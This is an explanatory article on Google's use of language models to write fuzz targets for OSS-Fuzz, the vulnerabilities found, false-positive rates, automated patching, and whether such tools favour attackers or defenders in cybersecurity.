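# What Oliver Chang's AI fuzzing results imply for attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

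## What did Oliver Chang's team show?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Some crashes come from vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a machine. Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. In 2023, Google engineers began using large language models to write part of the test code that the service depends on. *Leveling Up Fuzzing*, a Google blog post from November 2024, reported 26 new vulnerabilities found this way.

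Oliver Chang works on OSS-Fuzz in Google's Open Source Security Team. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, he wrote the November 2024 post with his colleagues Dongge Liu and Jonathan Metzman.

Others have since cited the result in arguments about the offense–defense balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. A tool that makes flaws cheaper to find could shift the balance either way, depending on who finds a flaw first and how quickly someone fixes it.

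### Why most code went untested

A fuzzer needs a fuzz target, or harness, which is a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software under test. To fuzz a library that reads image files, for instance, a developer writes a few lines that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library's image-reading function. The fuzzer then runs the target repeatedly with different bytes. Code coverage is the number or share of a program's lines that the tests execute, and fuzzing cannot expose a bug on a line that no target reaches.

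By August 2023 OSS-Fuzz served more than 1,000 projects and had led to fixes for over 10,000 vulnerabilities. Yet Google reported that month that it covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. Coverage was low mostly because fuzz targets take work to write. Each one requires knowledge of the particular project, and the maintainers who would have to write a full set are often volunteers. Developers can also become complacent once their project is enrolled. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes some who treat fuzzing as a box to tick and forget about it, even when coverage is poor.

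In the August 2023 experiment, the team tried to spare maintainers the work of writing fuzz targets. An existing tool, Fuzz Introspector, identified a poorly covered piece of code. The team's software put that code into a prompt, a language model wrote a target, and the software ran the target and measured any change in coverage. If the target did not compile (turn into a working program), the software sent the error messages to the model, which tried again.

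At first, none of the generated fuzz targets compiled. After the team revised the prompts several times, coverage of the sample projects rose by between 1.5 and 31 percentage points. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage went from 38% to 69%. The team estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match this, and several years to do the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz. Using one generated target, the fuzzer also found an already public OpenSSL vulnerability in code that fuzzing had not previously covered.

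### From a draft target to a patch

Chang's team divides a developer's work on a fuzz target into five steps: drafting the target, fixing compilation errors, fixing mistakes that appear when the target runs, running it at length and triaging the crashes, and patching the vulnerabilities. In August 2023 the model drafted targets and fixed compilation errors. It still did only those two steps in January 2024, when the team open-sourced the framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen. By November 2024 the model was also fixing runtime mistakes and triaging crashes, and the team planned to have it patch vulnerabilities too.

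To write the draft, the model receives the name and source code of the function to test and the code of functions that call it. Because models tend to invent whatever a prompt leaves out, the team built an index of OSS-Fuzz projects that automatically supplies definitions, cross-references and existing unit tests. Google attributes the improvement during 2024 to this extra context and the longer cycle of testing and revision.

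Compilation errors are fairly mechanical to fix, because the compiler reports what is wrong and where. Fixing runtime errors takes more understanding of the software. In one of the team's examples, a target for the database engine SQLite tried to open stored data in a table that did not exist. The model identified the problem and added commands to create the table first. Without that fix, the target would have kept crashing because of an error in its own code.

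Triage means deciding whether a crash or report is a real vulnerability, what causes it and how serious it is. The team's worked example is a crash the fuzzer produced in snappy, a compression library. The program had read memory it had already released, and the crash report pointed to a line in snappy's compression code, so the bug appeared to be in snappy.

The model received the report, the target and the relevant source code, and had to say whether the fault lay in the target or in the project. It traced the fault to the target, which had stored its test data in temporary memory and passed snappy the addresses. That memory was no longer valid when snappy read it. Any library would fail if a caller did this, so snappy's maintainers had nothing to fix. The team did not ask the model to judge severity, and one example chosen by the team cannot establish how often the model gets such cases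 right.

Google developed automated patching separately. In January 2024 it described an experiment in which language models wrote and tested fixes for known bugs, resolving 15% of the targeted bugs before human review of the best candidates. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, to eligible reports of memory bugs in C and C++ projects (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google engineers review each patch while the feature is in beta.

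### Coverage gains and 26 vulnerabilities

By January 2024 the team had tried the method on more than 300 C and C++ projects and had added coverage in 160 of them. By November it had added coverage in 272 projects, for a total of over 370,000 newly covered lines of code. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

That last percentage mainly reflects how narrow the old testing was. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen* reproduces, identifies the software as oneDNN and gives its total size as 210 lines, but the newly covered code is about 26 times as long. The total counts only code that the old, human-written targets compiled, and the new targets brought in much more. The count of 370,000 lines is more informative, although the team did not publish a new average to compare with the 30% of 2023.

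The 26 vulnerabilities are interesting because they were in projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. More computing time on the old targets had not exposed them. They added little to OSS-Fuzz's total, which by then was more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

The documentation later listed 30 findings under the looser heading "bugs/vulnerabilities", without severity ratings. Nineteen are out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the memory set aside for the data. These flaws can crash a program or leak information, but they are usually less useful to an attacker than flaws that allow writing to memory.

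The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Chang's team reported it on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix on 16 October. The team believes the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

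OpenSSL (2024) rated the severity as Low. The flaw affects rarely used functions for one family of elliptic curves, and causes trouble only if an application accepts unusual curve settings from an untrusted source. OpenSSL could not easily rule out that an attacker might use the flaw to run code, but it knew of no protocol that allowed the problematic values and thought it unlikely that any vulnerable application existed. It therefore added the fix to its source code but did not release new versions early. ReversingLabs described the flaw as "critical", though Google had used that word for the OpenSSL library, not the flaw.

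Chang's team also found a new bug in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data. A human-written target already fuzzed the function containing the bug, but a model-written target exercised that function differently and exposed it. The team concluded that line coverage is an incomplete measure, because a test can execute every line of a function and still miss the combination of settings and inputs that makes it fail. If so, the 30% average coverage of 2023 overstated how thoroughly fuzzing had checked even the covered code, and it is worth writing new targets for code that already has some.

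The team had first announced a cJSON bug in January 2024, alongside one in the libplist library. The documentation lists only one cJSON bug, as does a second copy at Ecosyste.ms, so both announcements appear to concern the same bug, and the figure of 26 is probably a running total. Red Hat's *Bug 2368279 (CVE-2023-53154)* (2025) also rates the cJSON flaw as low severity. Both cases the team chose to highlight are therefore minor security problems, whatever they show about testing.

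### Limits of the results

Google called the OpenSSL flaw one of the first in critical software "discovered by LLMs", which gives the model generous credit. The model wrote the fuzz target, and the fuzzer, a conventional program, then generated the input that caused the crash. The model did not have to identify anything wrong in OpenSSL's code. The phrase better describes an agentic bug finder such as Google's Big Sleep, which reads code and tests for the bugs it suspects.

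The team also did not report building an exploit, the code or input that uses a vulnerability to compromise a system, for any of the 26 vulnerabilities. A crash proves that the software can fail, but not that an attacker could benefit from the failure. OpenSSL considered that unlikely for the vulnerability in its own software.

The team also still needed people to review triage, and in November 2024 it listed becoming "confident about not requiring human review" as future work. It suspected that its results contained more vulnerabilities, which suggests that sorting crashes had become a bottleneck. The headline numbers come from a limited comparison, because the team measured its new targets against existing ones and not against what a skilled engineer might have written with the same time and money.

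None of the three posts from 2023 and 2024 gives a cost per vulnerability or a false-positive rate, the share of crashes that do not reflect a real bug in the project. In October 2025, *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Chang co-authored, tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than those available in 2024. The run produced 4,835 crashes, and the system itself marked 70% of them as false positives.

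The high rate follows from how OSS-Fuzz-Gen works. It targets functions deep inside a program, where coverage is low, and calls them directly, bypassing the code that would normally check their input. In one of the paper's examples, a function read the last two bytes of its input without checking that the input had at least two bytes. The program rejects any input shorter than three bytes before calling that function, so the crash could not happen in practice.

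Amusuo and colleagues added a second agent to filter out such cases by looking for a route from the program's public entry points to the crash. It rejected more than half of the crashes that the system had attributed to the project. But they reviewed 20 of its analyses by hand and found only ten reliable. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it gave the same result all three times for only 68% of them. A maintainer who received these reports unfiltered would have good reason to stop reading them, and Amusuo and colleagues warn that false reports damage trust in the OSS-Fuzz team.

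Later tools have improved on this. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents and reports that it found 102 bugs and had a false-positive rate of about 20%, compared with 94% or more for three earlier tools. Those numbers come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 70%.

Model access cost little. Amusuo and colleagues put it at under $1 per target and an average of $43.50 per project, or $14,616 for all 336 projects. For comparison, Google offers outside developers up to $15,000 for a single integration that reaches 50% coverage, although the generated targets averaged only about 8%. These figures exclude the computing time needed for fuzzing, which the researchers expect to cost far more than writing the targets, and the hours that people spend checking crashes. The price per vulnerability is also unknown, because the researchers did not establish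 how many of the crashes in the run were real bugs.

### What the team wrote about attackers and defenders

Chang's team presents the work as a contribution to defence. They say its purpose is to find vulnerabilities "before malicious attackers could exploit them", and in the November 2024 post they write of strengthening "the arsenal of defenders everywhere". These statements describe the team's intent. In the posts, they do not compare what attackers and defenders would each gain from the method, or argue that defenders would gain more. People who cite the 26 vulnerabilities as evidence that AI favours defence are drawing their own conclusion.

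In the January 2024 post, Google said that security improves only if bugs are patched, and that the industry had long struggled to find the engineering hours to fix bugs as fast as it found them. The team kept detailed experiment reports private because they might contain undisclosed vulnerabilities. Anyone can use the framework under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and it works with OpenAI's models as well as Google's.

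### OSS-Fuzz-Gen in 2026

Public development of OSS-Fuzz-Gen has slowed. SourcePulse's *oss-fuzz-gen*, a page that tracks activity on open-source projects, showed in late May 2026 that the code had last changed two months earlier and that nobody had opened an issue or proposed a change in the previous 30 days. OSS-Fuzz itself had received an update within the past day. The public tally of finds was still 30, the number Amusuo and colleagues gave in October 2025, though the list may just be out of date.

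Chang's published research has moved to false alarms. Researchr's *Oliver Chang* lists him as an author of a 2026 conference paper on lessons from reducing false positives in OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Elsewhere at Google, newer projects give the model a larger role. Mantis, which Google open-sourced in September 2026 according to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), uses agents to find, reproduce and fix vulnerabilities. Kilian and Ingram argue that projects still need conventional fuzzing beside such tools, because agents that scan code raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. They say OSS-Fuzz has a false-positive rate near zero. That rate covers the validated bugs that the service reports to maintainers, whereas the 70% in the 2025 paper covers raw crashes from newly generated targets.

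## Does fuzzing at scale favour defenders?

The argument that cheap fuzzing favours defenders assumes that a program contains a limited number of bugs that a given tool can find. If the program's maintainers run the tool first and fix those bugs, an attacker who runs the same tool later finds nothing. Each fix also stops every attacker from using that bug. So the cheaper fuzzing becomes, the faster defenders should be able to eliminate the bugs it can find.

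Defenders also start with some advantages. They have the source code for commercial software, and attackers usually do not. This advantage is smaller in open source, where everyone can read the code and see changes as developers make them, although maintainers can still test a change before they release it. Defenders may also have more computing power. By 2020 Google was fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that maintainers also have complete build systems and test suites, know how people use the software, and can ship a fix.

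### Who has used the results this way

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cite the August 2023 OSS-Fuzz experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which analyses open models, AI models whose weights anyone can download. They examine marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond what existing tools or closed models already allow. Automated vulnerability detection is one of their two worked cases.

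Kapoor and colleagues noted that attackers need only one working vulnerability, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But attackers have used fuzzers for years, so much of this risk already existed. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, because a provider cannot easily tell whether someone looking for bugs is a defender or an attacker. Under the heading "ease of defense", they cited the OSS-Fuzz experiment as an example of language models improving defenders' tools. They judged the marginal risk at the time to be low.

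That judgement depends little on the fuzzing result, which Kapoor and colleagues cite only for its gains in coverage. They rely more on the openly stated assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that the offense–defense balance will not change dramatically as models improve. The last assumption comes close to assuming the answer to the wider question. Their conclusion was also about the open models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

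In October 2025, Google executives made the broader claim that AI can create a "decisive advantage for cyber defenders" (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). They cite Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz as proof that AI can find zero-days in well-tested software (zero-days are vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed). That advantage depends on fixing the bugs too, which their evidence does not cover. They expect people to find it increasingly hard to keep up with the discoveries, which was their reason for building CodeMender.

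### More searching can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attackers and defenders both searching harder for vulnerabilities. In the model, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The two sides search independently, and nobody introduces new vulnerabilities in the meantime. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a vulnerability that the defender has missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is:

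A × (N − D) / N

This is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has not found. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, it gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Share the defender has missed | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
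| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same bugs, so the defender misses most of the bugs the attacker finds. Once the defender has found more than half of all the bugs, it has already found most of the attacker's. The attacker also needs more effort to expect a single zero-day as the defender finds more bugs. If there are ten bugs, it needs one unit of effort when the defender has found none, two when the defender has found five, and ten when the defender has found nine.

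The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for bugs does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the particular bugs that defenders fix. In the model, that is roughly true when both sides have found only a small share of the bugs, but it stops being true as they find more.

Automation could also help defenders if both sides use similar, highly optimised tools, because they may then tend to find the same bugs, and a bug that both find is no use to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe could not say which effect would dominate in the short run. They thought automation would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of their vulnerabilities, and find them faster than developers introduced new ones.

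Open-source software does not look close to that point, given how much code OSS-Fuzz had left untested in 2023. More recent evidence comes from a Mozilla report, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, of 271 bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model identified for Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. It already had its own fuzzing infrastructure and built the new search on top of it. A better tool therefore increases the number of findable bugs, and defenders who had found nearly all the bugs their older tools could find may be near the top of the table again.

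### The rising price of the next bug

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that each unit of effort finds as many bugs as the last, although they report that diminishing returns would not change the overall pattern. Returns from fuzzing diminish steeply. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

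Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that the number of machines has to multiply for each additional bug found in the same time. This is because a few bugs are easy to trigger and a great many are very hard to trigger. The easy ones turn up early, and each later bug may take as much fuzzing as everything before it. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timings of their experiments, assuming that machines lose no time coordinating, so the number of machines needed in practice would be higher.

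As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a defender has spent 1,000 machine-months fuzzing a library and fixed every bug it found, and each doubling of the total effort exposes one more bug. An attacker running the same fuzzer on the same targets is in effect continuing the defender's search. The attacker would have to double the total effort, spending another 1,000 machine-months, to expect a first new bug. Two bugs would take 3,000 machine-months, five would take 31,000, and ten more than a million.

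Böhme and Falk give a similar example at Google's scale. Suppose Google no longer finds new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. They estimate that once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five others in a month.

This would keep out attackers with few resources, but the barrier is lower than it looks from the exponential figures. An attacker may need only one bug, and in the illustration, finding the first one takes no more machine time than the defender has already used. Attackers can also concentrate on one project, while OSS-Fuzz has to divide its machines among more than 1,000. If the defender had spread the same 1,000 machine-months evenly over 1,000 projects, an attacker could match the defender's effort on any one of them by running one machine for a month.

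### What a head start protects

The calculation also assumes that both sides run the same fuzzer on the same targets. Böhme and Falk point out that fuzzing finds most of the vulnerabilities in a previously unfuzzed target with relatively few resources. A new fuzz target can reach code that the earlier machine-months of fuzzing never did. Whoever writes it can find the easy bugs in that code without first repeating the defender's work.

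Chang's team found its 26 vulnerabilities this way, and its cJSON bug was in a function that an existing fuzz target exercised. So a defender's head start protects only the code that their fuzz targets reach, and only for the settings and inputs those targets test.

Changing the fuzzer or its starting inputs can help in the same way. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. When Google tried a practice problem involving the Linux kernel in 2024, hours of fuzzing did not easily find the vulnerability unless the fuzzer started with inputs close to the answer. Google's engineers suggested asking a language model to write such inputs.

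Defenders can write new fuzz targets too, and at under $1 each in model fees they can afford a lot of them. But they have to cover all the code that matters, while an attacker can pick a neglected part. Language models therefore reduce the importance of computing power, in which Google has a lead that few attackers could match. Knowing which code to test, and how, matters more, and having more computing power does not guarantee that knowledge.

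### Whether defenders fix what they find

The argument depends on defenders fixing the bugs they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes they do, since a bug in the model stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender discovers it. If defenders fixed only 80% of the bugs they discovered, two of the ten in the table would stay open even after both sides had found all ten. Attackers could also find these unfixed bugs easily. Böhme and Falk estimate that 512 machines could rediscover in under a minute what one machine had found in six hours.

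Defenders have a good record with conventional fuzzing. By Google's count, more than 11,000 of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found had been fixed by June 2024. This suggests that maintainers could handle a large number of reliable reports over several years, although the total does not show how many reports went unfixed.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated finding and fixing together in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams reached the August 2025 final, where their systems had to work without human help. The systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code from real-world software in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Early press reports gave lower percentages because the organisers had first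 counted 70 planted vulnerabilities. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. Teams in the final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six vulnerabilities in C. Six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages with planted vulnerabilities. Still, Chang's team had tested its method on C and C++ projects, so patching was weak in the part of open source where the team's results matter most.

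A scoring algorithm judged the patches in the competition, but in ordinary development a maintainer has to decide whether to accept each patch. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this kind of human work is becoming the main limit on dealing with vulnerabilities. They divide the work into producing a candidate report, confirming it, assessing its impact, preparing a fix, and getting the fix reviewed and released. Language models have made the first stage much less work. The later stages still take experts' time, and more reports add to that work.

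Pesoli and colleagues' clearest numbers come from an earlier collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla on Firefox. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Mozilla had to consider about five reports for every vulnerability, though some of the others may still have been useful. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all the reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 if an expert earning $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each. They used assumed rates because neither company published how long the checking took.

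Mozilla had the staff and systems to fix 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Its process removed duplicate reports, tested patches and tracked them through to release. A small open-source project may have one or two volunteers to do all this in the evenings. They may have to work through unfamiliar code and check several versions of the software just to reject a false report. Pesoli and colleagues propose that organisations that find bugs in open-source software should pay to confirm them and prepare patches before reporting them. They would measure success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

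Google has also struggled to review bug reports. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty programme for its open-source software, which includes Go and Angular. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

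The halt does not affect OSS-Fuzz, and researchers can still submit findings to some of Google's other programmes. It mainly shows how unchecked reports can crowd out good ones. But it also weakens one of the defences Kapoor and colleagues counted on. They wrote that bug bounties favour defenders to some extent, because they give people who find bugs a reason to report them.

### Automated triage and patching

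AI might also take over the checking and fixing. CodeMender is Google's main attempt at this. It looks for the root cause of a vulnerability, writes a patch and passes it to other agents that check for mistakes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google DeepMind contributed 72 of CodeMender's fixes to open-source projects in the first six months of development, some of them as large as 4.5 million lines. By comparison, OSS-Fuzz had averaged roughly 700 fixed vulnerabilities every six months. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the pace depended partly on how many patches people could review.

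In July 2026, Google began offering customers a managed version of CodeMender, which builds and runs exploits in a customer-controlled sandbox to check whether a vulnerability is exploitable, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. This check goes further than the triage in Chang's work, where the model only had to decide whether a crash was the project's fault. If it works reliably, it would help maintainers decide which bugs to fix first.

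According to Kilian and Ingram, Google tests whether each CodeMender patch compiles, stops the crash and leaves the software's other functions working before OSS-Fuzz sends it to a maintainer. Google also withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. These precautions matter because many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches maintainers have accepted. That number would be the best test of the reply, especially after the beta, when Google's engineers are due to stop reviewing each patch.

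An accepted patch does not protect users until they install it, and writing patches faster does not shorten that delay. OpenSSL could reasonably leave its low-severity fix for a later release, but the delay matters more when a bug is serious.

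## What do attackers gain from the same tools?

Attackers can use almost everything Chang's team built. The team released OSS-Fuzz-Gen publicly, and OSS-Fuzz is open source. In 2024 Google told teams entering DARPA's competition that they could easily reuse OSS-Fuzz's fuzzing engines and other tools. A criminal group can reuse them too, without telling anyone what it is testing or what it has found.

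Like Google, the group would have to sort through false alarms, which make up most crashes from generated fuzz targets. But a maintainer has to investigate every plausible crash and write a fix that doesn't break anything, while an attacker can drop any case that looks difficult.

### One flaw in a neglected program

Many flaws are of no use to an attacker. OpenSSL's developers, for example, doubted that anyone could exploit the one Chang's team found. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and attackers who don't care which program they break into can keep trying until something works.

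As an invented example, suppose an attacker examines 20 neglected programs and has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Searching many programs helps a criminal who will rob anyone more than a spy who needs to get into one particular organisation, although a large organisation also gives the spy many programs to examine.

OSS-Fuzz leaves out most of the world's software, including software that attackers exploit. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 495 vulnerabilities that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. About a third were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress plugins. These add-ons have little in common with the C and C++ libraries that Chang's team tested. Better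 record-keeping explains part of the number, because security firms have catalogued far more plugin flaws since 2024.

### Fuzzing without source code

Keeping source code private gives companies some protection, because outsiders see only the compiled program. In *LibLMFuzz*, Hardgrove and Hastings (2025) tested how far a language model could get without the source. They gave it compiled versions of four widely used Linux libraries. For each of the 558 functions they considered suitable for fuzzing, it wrote a fuzz target that compiled. It needed 1,601 drafts, 76% of which passed a short trial run. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is small by current standards, and most runs fitted within a day's free allowance.

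Many of the targets were shallow, however. A compiled library contains little information about the kind of data each function expects. One cJSON function, for example, expected a structured object, but the model's target passed it an arbitrary number. Hardgrove and Hastings did not measure how much code the targets exercised. The four libraries were also open source, and the model sometimes added real functions that nobody had shown it. It had partly learned the libraries in training, so it would probably do worse on a private one.

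Defenders with the source code can still write better fuzz targets than this tool generates. But attackers without the source can now generate rough targets with little effort, and even these may find the easy bugs in code that nobody has fuzzed. Hardgrove and Hastings built the tool for security researchers, who often have to test software without its source.

### Slow updates

Large organisations usually take 30 to 90 days to install fixes, according to Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's threat research group. Halfway through 2026, 46% of the vulnerabilities Talos listed as under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. In VulnCheck's data, 148 of the 495 vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year before the first known attack.

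Finding more bugs can help attackers even when defenders find the bugs first, because attackers learn of each flaw from its announcement and can use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

Users have nothing to install until a fix is available. In VulnCheck's report, Patrick Garrity (2026) followed 1,611 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of bugs found by its Claude models and counted only 27 released patches by 21 July. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic had not kept the ledger up to date, but a backlog is to be expected given how little time many maintainers have.

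### Does AI follow the pattern of fuzzing?

Attackers could also use fuzzing, and defenders coped. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson of New York University, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2026, take OSS-Fuzz as the model of a successful response, in which defenders ran fuzzing at scale on software that everyone depended on. They think the comparison with AI is limited, because prompting a model doesn't require the specialists that fuzzing did.

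Chang's results show that a model can now write fuzz targets that used to require someone who knew the project. This removes a barrier for criminals, but also for volunteers. The skill that mainly held attackers back was turning a crash into a working exploit, which OSS-Fuzz-Gen does not do.

In NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, Cappos and Johnson conclude that automated patching and restrictions on AI models will not be enough. They recommend that developers make software harder to attack from the start by using memory-safe languages (which prevent most memory errors automatically), sandboxing (which limits the damage a compromised program can do) and formal verification (mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires). Memory-safe languages would prevent most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz-Gen found, which were mainly out-of-bounds reads.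 But rewriting old C libraries would take years, and users need protection in the meantime.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Withers (2025) says AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it lets them monitor more systems and respond to attacks in real time. Three developments could change this. The best models could become so expensive to run that defenders can't afford to check everything, while attackers can still afford to check one target. AI systems could carry out whole attacks without human help, faster than people can respond. And defenders may suffer more from AI's mistakes, because attackers can tolerate failures and collateral damage.

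The concern about cost applies more to agentic bug finders, which Kilian and Ingram consider too expensive for most projects to run continuously, than to generated fuzz targets, which are cheap. As defenders rely more on agents, they will have to choose what to check, and attackers can look at the rest. The concern about mistakes already applies to patching, because a bad patch can break a program for all its users, while a failed exploit may only waste some of the attacker's time.

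Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. They reviewed research papers and reports of real incidents, and rated AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but had not widely adopted it for triage and fixing. The researchers think the balance could eventually favour defenders, and suggest giving them early access to new models.

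The paper's evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker than its overall conclusion suggests. The large-scale attacks it describes mostly involve deceiving people, for example through phishing and deepfakes, and it found that most AI attacks on software existed only in research. Its account of defence is also dated, because OSS-Fuzz began sending out AI-written patches in July 2026.

Google's executives describe the near future differently. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote of a decisive advantage for defenders. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk" while defenders work through existing software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers also gain before defenders do.

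### A zero-day exploit developed with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source system administration tool. The exploit would have let them bypass two-factor authentication if they already had a user's password. Google told the tool's developers, who fixed the flaw. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the attackers' own errors had probably also hampered the exploit.

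Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. The published evidence is the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

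Fuzzing would probably not have caught this flaw. It was a mistake in the program's logic, so the program could run without crashing and still let the wrong person in. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that fuzzers are designed to detect crashes, while language models are increasingly able to infer what a developer intended and spot where the code contradicts it. The computing power Google has put into OSS-Fuzz therefore gives defenders little advantage in finding such bugs, and defenders would need to run agentic bug finders too.

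### Attacks on vulnerabilities that AI found

VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities whose finders credited AI assistance. It had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which it compares with a rate of 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck concludes that AI-found vulnerabilities are no more likely to attract attacks than others, and that the hype about the danger exceeds the evidence so far.

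The two rates measure slightly different things, because the general rate divides all 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, whatever their age, by the number of newly published ones. Leaving out the 148 that had been public for over a year would lower it to about 1%. But with only 14 AI-found cases, the difference is too small to mean much.

The figures are also early. Anthropic's large bug-hunting programme started only in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Evidence of an attack often appears long after a vulnerability becomes public. This delay has less effect on the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication. That number stayed at roughly 200, close to the 2024 and 2025 figures, although the number of published vulnerabilities had risen by 45% in six months.

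Google's data, which run to August, look somewhat worse for defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines disclosures and attacks from January 2025 onwards. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Those 141 were still only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

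Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, breaks down the increase:

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already disclosed (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

Most of the growth came from vulnerabilities that were already public. Google raised the possibility that attackers are using AI to turn public fixes and announcements into exploits more quickly. Zero-days also rose, reaching 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, but the zero-day count is the number to watch because it should fall if defenders' head start in finding bugs is working.

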